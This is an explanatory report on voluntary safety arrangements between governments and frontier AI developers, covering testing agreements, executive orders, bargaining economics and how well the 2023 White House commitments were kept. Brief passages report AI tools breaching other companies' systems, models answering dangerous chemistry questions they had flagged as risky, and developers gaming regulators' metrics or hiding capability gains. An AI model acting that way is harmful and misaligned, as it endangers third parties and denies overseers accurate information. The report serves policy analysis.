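# How governments and AI companies bargain over safety testing and commitments for frontier models

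## What are voluntary safety arrangements, and who makes them?

A voluntary safety arrangement is an understanding about safety between a government and a company that trains advanced AI models, which no statute requires the company to enter. Most of the safety promises that leading AI companies have made to governments since 2023 have been voluntary. Some arrangements are promises that executives announce at the White House. Others are agreements that let a government laboratory test a model before its public release. One arrangement, in June 2026, was a request that a company hold back a product.

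The companies in these arrangements are developers, meaning those that train frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its time. According to Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, such models can reason through complex problems, write software and power agents, which are AI systems that use digital tools on their own. The definition is relative, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, and any rule tied to the frontier needs updating. A US executive order of June 2026 includes an instruction to "develop and maintain" a testing process, presumably because the frontier keeps moving, according to the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

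### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its protections work. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Capability tests focus on skills that would help someone do great harm, mainly carrying out cyberattacks and making biological or chemical weapons. In a typical cyber test, testers give the model real software and ask it to write a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in the software to break in. OpenAI ran such tests on its model GPT-5.6 Sol with the browsers Firefox and Chrome. Fortune (2026) reported that Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. In chemistry and biology, testers often look for "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows.

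A model's behaviour is a separate question from its capability, because a model that can break into a computer may not do so while doing another task. The question became pressing in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

Safeguards are measures that limit misuse or harmful behaviour, such as refusals, filters, access limits and security. A model's ability doesn't guarantee strong safeguards, as a chemistry test called DualChem shows. Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, made the test with the US government's testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the results. The test has 600 questions, most of them ambiguous, such as how to carry out a synthesis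 that could yield either a useful substance or a dangerous one. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. When a model identified a question as possibly dangerous, it usually still answered. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern.

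Safeguards also make it harder to measure a model's abilities. If a model refuses a question about nerve agents, the tester learns little about whether it could have answered correctly. To find out, the tester needs a version without the refusals, and if the model's parameters are not public, only the developer can supply one.

### Why governments depend on developers

The first difficulty in testing a model before release is getting access to it. The model normally runs only on machines that its developer controls or rents, so a government without a legal power to inspect it has to ask the developer and accept conditions in return. For example, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes early government access subject to protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and to limits on use and disclosure.

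Expertise is scarce too. When US officials tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer questions, a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). This makes sense because the people who built a model know it best, but it also means that the company being tested helps officials understand what they are testing. DualChem came about in a similar way. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that Scale had the skill and capacity to build evaluations, while the government knew the risks and could bring people together. Scale sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in presenting the arrangement this way.

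The third thing governments lack is computing power. OpenAI told Fortune that it had spent 700,000 GPU hours attacking its own system in search of weaknesses. A GPU is the type of chip that runs AI models, and a single one would need about eighty years to do that much work. To repeat the search, a government laboratory would have to own enough chips or borrow them, quite possibly from the developer.

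Governments contribute their own classified knowledge of weapons and attackers' methods. They can also keep a test secret, so that firms cannot train their models on its questions. Fenkell pointed out that models "overfit" to widely circulated tests, meaning that they learn the test and their scores stop measuring the skill.

### The operative standard: test, threshold and response

The operative standard determines how a model reaches the public. It combines a test, a threshold and a required response, so a promise to test a model settles very little by itself. The threshold is the level of measured ability at which a duty, restriction or safeguard begins to apply, and the response is what the firm must then do.

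The outcome of an arrangement depends on each of its parts. Suppose that evaluators give a new model 100 programs, each with a hidden flaw, allow it one hour per program, and count the working attacks it produces. If it produces 20 or more, the firm may release it only to approved defenders of hospitals and power grids for the first 30 days. If it produces 14, the firm can sell it to anyone immediately.

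Changing the test, the threshold or the required response can change the outcome for the same model. If the evaluators allow ten hours per program instead of one, the model scores 27, and the firm must hold it back for a month. If the test stays at one hour but the threshold drops to 10, the model's score of 14 is over the threshold, and the same delay applies. If the test allows ten hours and the threshold stays at 20, but a firm whose model reaches it need only notify the government, the firm can send its letter and begin sales that afternoon.

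Real standards have the same three parts, though different parties may be responsible for each. OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on thresholds and responses, has a threshold called "Cyber Critical", which OpenAI judged that Sol had not crossed. OpenAI still released Sol to a limited group first because the US government asked it to. So the standard that governed Sol's first weeks was not simply the one in OpenAI's published policy.

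Under Executive Order 14409, the test and the threshold are classified, and a model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The designation depends only on advanced cyber abilities. The response is to give the government early access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", the organisations chosen to receive it ahead of general release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, which found no other substantive difference between the two texts.

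### Four kinds of arrangement

Voluntary safety arrangements differ in who signs them, what the firm promises, whether the text is public, and what happens if the firm breaks its promises. Nearly all of them fall into four kinds.

In a public pledge, several firms make the same promises together in a text anyone can read. The leading example is the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments, including internal and external security testing before release, protection for unreleased model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model), and public reports on what their systems can and cannot do. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) reports that eight more companies signed two months later.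 The White House text does not specify particular tests, thresholds or penalties. A firm that breaks such a pledge risks damaging its reputation and may make the government more willing to legislate.

The September 2026 accord is also a public pledge. President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the one-page agreement, which Trump called "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). News outlets differ on its title; Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

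In a bilateral testing agreement, a developer promises a government body access to its models, often before release, and the government body promises to test them and keep what it learns confidential. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements* (2026) lists three that the US testing centre signed on a single day in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover pre-deployment evaluations and targeted research. The public usually learns of such agreements from an announcement and does not see the detailed terms. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reports that officials do not block releases under them, but suggests that the reviews could still shape how and when models come out. A firm that stopped cooperating would not be fined, but it would lose the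 relationship and any goodwill that came with it.

A code of practice backed by law can resemble a pledge, since it is public and firms choose whether to sign it, but the legal duties behind it apply whether or not they sign. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for example, sets out ways for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A developer that doesn't sign must show some other way of meeting those duties, and any developer that fails to meet them can be fined.

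A government may ask a company to limit a particular release without a signature or common text. GPT-5.6 is the clearest example. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI then announced a limited preview, saying the government had requested it. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the preview went to around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the broad release about two weeks later.

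Nobody said in public what would have followed a refusal, but OpenAI had a recent example. Two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had switched both off for everyone (Kahn, 2026). The department later let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026), and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the return of Fable 5. An export-control order has the force of law, so it is not a voluntary arrangement. It is part of the background threat, which is the law, executive action or other loss that a firm expects if it does not agree.

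The review framework under Executive Order 14409 does not fit neatly into any of the four types. Companies can choose not to take part, and the order states that it does not create a mandatory licence. The framework is therefore voluntary, like a testing agreement, but the same framework applies to every company that joins, and its terms are secret. Officials had finished the framework by early August 2026. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House planned to show it only to a select group of companies, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September.

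### The government bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is the US Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The older abbreviation is still more familiar. The White House plans to take in three of the centre's senior officials, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

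UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British government's research body for testing advanced models, and it works by agreement with developers.

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) highlights the NSA's role because the agency is not a civilian regulator.

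The European AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can rely on that law when a developer does not cooperate.

### Chronology, July 2023 to December 2026

The "Super Intelligence Force" in the table below is a body Trump announced in early October 2026, after the September accord, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

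| Date | Event | Announced or reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House | White House |
| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies make matching commitments | Akin Gump |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and developers meet at Bletchley Park; the UK launches its AI Safety Institute | UK government |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit | UK and South Korean governments |
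| 29 August 2024 | The US AI Safety Institute announces testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Commerce Department |
| 14 February 2025 | The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute | UK government |
| 3 June 2025 | The US institute becomes CAISI | Commerce Department |
| 10 July 2025 | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appears | European Commission |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin to apply | European Commission |
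| 5 May 2026 | CAISI signs testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Digital Policy Alert |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Federal Register |
| 12 June 2026 | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a Commerce Department order | Kahn |
| 26 June 2026 | OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 | Axios |
| 26 June 2026 | The Commerce Department clears Mythos 5 for a small group of users | Fortune |
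| 1 July 2026 | Fable 5 is back online worldwide | Bove |
| 8 July 2026 | News breaks that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release | Axios |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 broadly | Axios |
| 3 August 2026 | A White House official says the voluntary cyber tests are final | Rozen |
| 4 August 2026 | Companies review the draft framework in Washington | Forlini |
| September 2026 | Trump orders agencies to adopt the term "superintelligence" | Giella |
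| 29 September 2026 | Trump and company leaders sign the September accord | Rugaber and colleagues |
| Early October 2026 | Trump announces the "Super Intelligence Force" | CBS News |
| 12 October 2026 | News breaks of the plan to move three CAISI officials to the White House | Reuters |
| 28 October 2026 | Scale AI publishes DualChem | FedScoop |
| 6 December 2026 | Some federal agencies still use the term "AI" | Giella |

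## Why would a firm agree to what no law requires?

A firm may agree to a safety measure because it expects something worse if it refuses. Economists worked out this explanation in the 1990s for pollution agreements, in which a company promised a regulator to cut its emissions and the regulator held off seeking a law. Much of the later work builds on a model in Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998).

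Firms will do some safety work without being threatened, because it is profitable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that sells other businesses access to its AI model. Those businesses bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the developer earns back part of what it spends on safety. Competition among the businesses generally increases that spending. The bargaining model in Fleckinger and Glachant's *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (2010) defines zero effort as the point at which a firm has already done everything that makes it money, so the bargaining covers only further effort, which reduces the firm's profit.

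### The range of possible agreements

The variable *a* is the firm's extra effort. It might be the amount of pollution a chemical company avoids, or an AI developer's weeks of outside testing, stronger safeguards or longer delay before release. If the talks fail, a law passes with probability *p*, and the firm must then make whatever effort the law requires.

In this model, the firm accepts an agreement if it costs no more than *p* times what complying with the law would cost, where *p* is the probability that the law passes. The regulator counts the firm's costs as well as the public's benefits, and accepts if the agreement is worth at least as much to society as waiting for a law that may never pass.

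A firm and a government can both gain from a voluntary agreement because it is often cheaper than a law. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) attributes the savings to lower administrative costs and to the firm's freedom to choose its own methods.

Suppose that a firm's effort *a* brings society a benefit of 20*a*. The effort costs the firm *a*² under an agreement and 1.2*a*² under a law, which is less flexible. The law would set *a* at 10, giving society a benefit of 200 at a cost to the firm of 120, for a net gain of 80.

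If *p* is 0.25, the firm expects to lose 0.25 × 120 = 30 by refusing, so it will accept any agreement where *a*² is at most 30, which means an effort of up to about 5.5. The regulator expects 0.25 × 80 = 20 from waiting, so it needs 20*a* − *a*² to be at least 20, which requires an effort of at least about 1.1. The two can therefore agree on any effort from about 1.1 to 5.5. If *p* rises to 0.5, the firm expects to lose 60 and the regulator expects to gain 40, and the range shifts up to about 2.3–7.7.

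| Probability of a law | Least effort the regulator accepts | Effort if bargaining power is equal | Most effort the firm accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.83 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 10.0 |

The threat determines the range of possible agreements, and where the two sides settle within it depends on their bargaining power. If the firm can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer when *p* is 0.25, it will offer 1.1, and the regulator will do no better by refusing. The firm then gives up about 1 to avoid an expected loss of 30. If the regulator makes the final offer instead, it can demand 5.5, five times as much under the same threat.

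For cases in between, Fleckinger and Glachant use a standard formula, the Nash bargaining solution. When the two sides have equal power, the solution is the effort that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. With *p* at 0.5, that effort is 5 and each side gains 35.

In this example, an effort of 10 is best for society because 20*a* − *a*² is highest there. The firm will agree to 10 only if 120*p* is at least 100, so *p* must be at least 0.83. Even at 0.83, a firm with all the bargaining power would agree to only 4.2. Segerson and Miceli likewise conclude, in general terms, that effort generally rises with the probability of a law, and that a high enough probability makes the best outcome possible but does not guarantee it.

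The example assumes that both sides agree on how likely the law is, but in practice they may not. Suppose the regulator puts the chance at 0.5 and the firm privately puts it at 0.04. The regulator will want at least 2.3 and the firm will go no higher than 2.2, so there will be no deal, even though both would have gained from one had they shared either belief. A government that wants voluntary agreements therefore has to make firms believe that something will happen if there is no agreement.

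Whether an agreement benefits everyone also depends on whether the regulator wants what is good for society. In Hansen's (1997) models, voluntary agreements can raise compliance costs and reduce social welfare. Giving the legislature an effective veto over agreements reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, and Congress has no such veto over a deal between the White House and a developer.

### Acting early to head off a law

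A firm can make some effort before anyone asks it to negotiate, so that fewer people think a law is worth fighting for. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, compare this to a company keeping a rival out of its market. Here the rival is the public, which has to spend time and money to organise and enter politics. Firms can discourage it from doing so by giving it part of what it wants in advance.

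Acting voluntarily can cost the firm far less than the law would, as a variation on the example shows. Suppose a campaign certain to win the law would cost citizens 120. The law would bring them 200, a net gain of 80, so they campaign. Now suppose the firm first raises its effort to slightly more than 4 on its own. Citizens already have a benefit of just over 80, so the law would add slightly less than 120, and the campaign is no longer worth its cost. The firm pays about 16 instead of 120.

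The citizens end up with about 80 either way, because they no longer have to pay for a campaign. But the effort is 4 instead of 10, which matters a great deal to anyone who is harmed by the remaining pollution and had no part in the calculation.

Maxwell and colleagues also looked for the effect in data on toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. They found that firms cut their releases when the threat grew, so firms seem to respond to the chance of a law well before it passes.

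Early action by a firm can also weaken the regulator's position in a later negotiation. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the firm first decides how much to do alone, then bargains with the regulator, who goes to the legislature if the talks fail. The regulator can make a law more likely through work such as gathering evidence and answering objections about competitiveness. This work takes resources, so the regulator does less of it when a law would add less. In the running example, a law is worth 80 if the firm has done nothing. If the firm is already making an effort of 3, society already has 60 − 9 = 51, and the law would add only 29.

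The firm's early effort therefore lowers *p*, and the firm uses it only when it reduces the effort the firm will later have to agree to. That happens when the firm faces a tough negotiator, since a weak one will give it most of what it wants anyway. Early effort before a negotiated agreement leaves society worse off than if the firm had waited, but the same effort makes society better off when the regulator cannot negotiate and can only seek a law. Fleckinger and Glachant also find that society would gain from forbidding a weak regulator to negotiate.

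By their definitions, a developer's published safety framework is self-regulation, and a testing agreement with CAISI is a voluntary agreement. A framework could therefore contain real safety work and still reduce what the government can obtain later. How much weight to give this harmful effect depends on whether officials can change the chance that a law passes. If they can change only how strict the law is, the effect disappears.

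### Free riding when there are several firms

When several firms could prevent a law by acting voluntarily, each would prefer that the others make the effort. Segerson and Miceli find that this can make an agreement less likely but does not always rule one out.

Suppose that five identical firms can avoid a law by making a total effort of 20 between them, that each firm's cost is the square of its effort, and that each expects to lose 30 if they fail. If all five share the work equally, each makes an effort of 4 and pays 16. If one firm refuses, the other four can each make an effort of 5 and pay 25, which is still less than 30, so they go ahead without it. If a second firm drops out, the remaining three would each have to make an effort of almost 7 and pay about 44. That is more than they expect to lose under the law, so they would not go ahead.

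The agreement therefore settles at four firms. No member wants to leave, because the agreement would then collapse and the firm would pay 30 instead of 25. The fifth firm pays nothing, so it has no reason to join. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) finds a similar result in a model where the industry faces an emissions tax if it misses a common target. In that model, some firms have an incentive to take part even though others ride free.

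Each of the four stays in because it knows the deal fails without it. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. If all firms benefit equally from the effort, whether or not they sign, no agreement survives unless the regulator sets a target for the whole industry. If signatories benefit more than outsiders, an agreement can survive, but only if its terms say it takes effect once enough firms have joined. The 2023 White House commitments had neither an industry-wide target nor a minimum number of signatories. A firm that left would not have ended the arrangement, so it had less reason to stay.

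Negotiating as a group can also weaken the terms firms agree to. *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) describes a "toughest firm principle", in which the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the outcome. If the principle carries over to AI, a joint pledge by all the leading developers will be close to what the most reluctant of them would accept.

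### When the regulator cannot measure the effort

So far the regulator has known how much effort the firm makes. Suppose instead that it can't tell, that *p* is 0.5, and that the firm agrees to an effort of 5 but delivers only 2. The firm saves 21. The agreement seemed to be worth 75 to society but is worth only 36, less than the 40 from waiting for the law. The regulator should have refused, provided that the law would have come with inspectors who could see how much effort the firm was making.

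This problem is severe in AI, where officials rely on developers' expertise. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker does not. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies it to AI, with the regulator as the rule-maker and model providers as the informed side. The regulator wants rules that lead each company to produce the regulator's preferred outcome by acting in its own interest.

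The revelation principle, a central theorem in the field, makes it easier to search for suitable rules. If any set of rules can achieve an outcome, so can a simpler set under which each company reports its private information and does best by reporting it honestly. For safety testing, that would mean setting the consequences so that a developer with weak safeguards gains nothing by presenting them as strong. A fixed passing score for release does the reverse, because it rewards a firm for reaching the score by any means.

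*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows ideas from banking supervision, identifies the most important weakness in its own proposal as developers' direct incentive to improve the numbers a regulator watches without reducing the underlying risk. Developers may also hide their progress if stricter duties begin at a certain level of ability.

### What happened in the chemical industry

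The US chemical industry is a good place to test the theory. Large factories have had to report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987, so researchers can compare the releases of firms that joined a voluntary programme with those of firms that did not.

The chemical industry's trade association created one such programme, Responsible Care, in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The association required all its members to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes listed procedures but let each firm set its own targets, so a company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress, and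 no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme worked. They studied 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from one of its size and type. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large companies and owned around a third of the facilities.

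Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. In King and Lenox's main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, but that method estimates the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. The data therefore provide only weak evidence that Responsible Care did harm, and none that it helped its members improve.

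The totals don't show this, because the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the decade. Non-members cut their emissions faster after 1990, while members kept roughly their old pace. The programme may have helped indirectly, by turning campaigners' attention towards the firms outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start.

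King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear power industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which an earlier study had judged highly successful. The institute oversaw fewer companies, and they competed less because the government regulated their markets. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which that study called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and the more successful ones often have third parties check compliance.

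The EPA's own voluntary programme, 33/50, had much clearer goals. It asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The industry met both goals, but the National Academies use the programme as an example of how hard it is to say why. Releases might have fallen anyway, as firms replaced old equipment or prepared for other rules. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* argues that people have tended to overstate what such programmes achieve, partly because they lacked a good baseline.

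Studies disagree about whether joining the 33/50 programme reduced companies' toxic releases. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical firms and concluded that it did, with public recognition among the reasons for joining. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied individual facilities from 1991 to 1995, all owned by participating companies, and found that releases of the target chemicals fell, but not because of participation. The second result deserves more weight because studying facilities avoids a bias that can arise from adding up a whole company's emissions, though it is less informative about whether the programme changed what companies did as a whole.

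Under the bargaining model, there is reason to expect a weak effect, because companies officially lost nothing by refusing to join 33/50. Innes and Sam (2008) note that the EPA had announced the programme was "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would face no extra scrutiny for staying out and get no relief for joining. The EPA's later Performance Track programme did offer rewards, including less frequent reporting and more flexible air permits.

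Broader reviews reach similar conclusions. *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies* (Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel, 2020) found that mandatory rules typically have a strong positive effect on firms' environmental performance, while voluntary pressure alone is unlikely to do much. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars, including Khanna and Damon, who think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong regulatory threat.

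### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI resembles the chemical industry of 1989 in several ways. Nash observes in a chapter for the National Academies that trade associations impose codes on their members in industries the public sees as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. One company's accident can damage all the others, so even careful firms have a reason to want common standards.

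Like the Responsible Care codes, many AI commitments require a firm to have a process, such as testing before release, but let the firm decide what result is good enough. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that AI developers define the risks, choose the criteria and interpret the results of their own commitments. Performance under the 2023 White House commitments varied, as one would expect from such a system. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave companies scores from 13.3% to 83.3%.

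The biggest difference is that AI safety has no equivalent of the emissions data King and Lenox used. Their study was possible only because a law made factories report their emissions of each chemical in pounds, whether or not they had joined Responsible Care. An AI developer can report how many hours of testing it did, but the harm that testing is meant to prevent may be rare, may never have happened before, and has no natural unit. Responsible Care's failure was hard to see even in one of the most closely measured industries in the country, so a similar failure in AI could go unnoticed for much longer.

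The bargaining model also leaves out how fast AI changes. It treats the required effort as fixed, but testing that is enough for this year's models may be far too little for next year's. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reviews older oversight mechanisms and points out that they were designed for slower technologies, single countries, and harms that people could describe in advance and mostly undo.

The threat also differs from the one Segerson and Miceli modelled, in which a legislature might pass a law for a whole industry. In the United States in 2026, developers had more reason to fear executive action, which needs no vote and can fall on a single firm. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* still described a world in which no institution could force a frontier developer to withdraw a product. Two months later, Anthropic switched off two AI models after a Commerce Department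 order. Segerson and Miceli's model would predict larger concessions from firms after such an event, but not that the concessions improve safety, since a regulator with that much power may want other things. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* lists some, including forced cooperation with intelligence services and retaliation against developers that have fallen out of political favour.

Competition between developers also matters. In the pollution model, an effort of 5 costs a firm 25 whatever its rivals do. In a race, effort also puts a firm behind its rivals. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a simple game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round, and the unsafe choice always earns more in that round. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, so the average length is nine. Each unsafe choice adds to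 the risk that the company loses everything at the end, including any prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that when people played a game of this kind, those who fell behind turned to unsafe development. These games are stylised, and a real developer has more than two options, but they suggest why a company might refuse to delay a release alone yet accept the same delay if its rivals accepted it too.

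That gives firms a motive for agreeing that has little to do with fear of the government. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) studies a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. A low minimum standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than having no rule, because the developer cuts its own safety work and leaves the specialist to meet the standard. But some well-chosen minimum standards make the product safer and leave both companies better off. Neither company can achieve this alone, because neither can be sure the other will do its share. Both would therefore want a rule that binds them, and regulation might arise for that reason.

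A voluntary agreement can do this job only if the companies cannot easily drop it, and *Who Can Say No?* gives reasons to doubt that they would be held to it. A developer facing a halt to work worth years of investment could withdraw from a contract, reorganise, or move the work to a country that the contract does not reach. The paper proposes that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers deal only with developers that accept outside supervision. This would hold developers that are already willing, but the paper concludes that governments will need licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions for the others.

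## What did firms promise in 2023 and 2024, and did they keep it?

Leading AI companies made public safety promises three times in 2023 and 2024, at the White House, at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain, and at a second summit in Seoul. They kept some of these promises but not others. Several were worded so loosely that outsiders cannot tell whether a company kept them.

### The White House commitments of 2023

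The first set of commitments took less than three months to negotiate, judging by the White House's list of meetings. In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies then asked for a second meeting, on cybersecurity threats. By 21 July seven companies had agreed to a text, and the administration had consulted 20 other governments about it. The list doesn't show who proposed or removed which clause, so we can learn little from it about what either side gave up.

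The bargaining model, in which a firm signs to avoid a law, only partly fits these talks. In July 2023 the administration announced that it was already drafting an executive order and would pursue legislation, and in September the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Signing could not prevent regulation. At most it could influence what the later rules contained, and the companies may have thought that was reason enough to sign.

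The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which gives the full text, limits the promises about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. These promises therefore didn't cover any model the seven companies had already released, and a company whose models trailed GPT-4 might never have had one that was covered. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

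The companies promised internal and external "red-teaming", in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. They said they would give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, models' use of tools, models that copy themselves, and bias. But they committed to developing a testing regime without setting a minimum amount of testing.

The security commitment is more concrete. Companies promised to limit access to unreleased model weights to staff who needed it for their jobs, set up "a robust insider threat detection program", and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

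The commitment on information sharing had the weakest wording. Companies would "work toward" it, and their one definite duty was to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared standards, so a company could meet most of the commitment by joining an association. The forum "can" help members exchange information about dangerous capabilities, and companies would engage with governments "as appropriate".

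Companies also promised to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, but the commitments set no deadline. Each report would include safety evaluations, with dangerous capabilities covered only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Fortune (2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

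The companies had good reason to do some of this work anyway. The text describes red-teaming as essential for building successful products and treats unreleased weights as "core intellectual property". A company that has paid to train a model has reason to guard it against theft even without a request from the president. Fleckinger and Glachant would count such work as zero effort because it is already profitable. It is hard to say how much the commitments added, since they didn't require companies to report what they were doing before they signed.

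### How sixteen companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most thorough check of whether the companies kept their promises. It covers the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, and zero for the rest.

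The researchers used only what companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports, model documentation and safety policies, and excluded leaks and press reports. They searched by hand, then used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. Their scores agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

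| Company | Signed | Indicators met, of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 37% |
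| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13% |

(The paper prints Adobe's score as 36.7%, but its own averages work only if Adobe scored 50%.)

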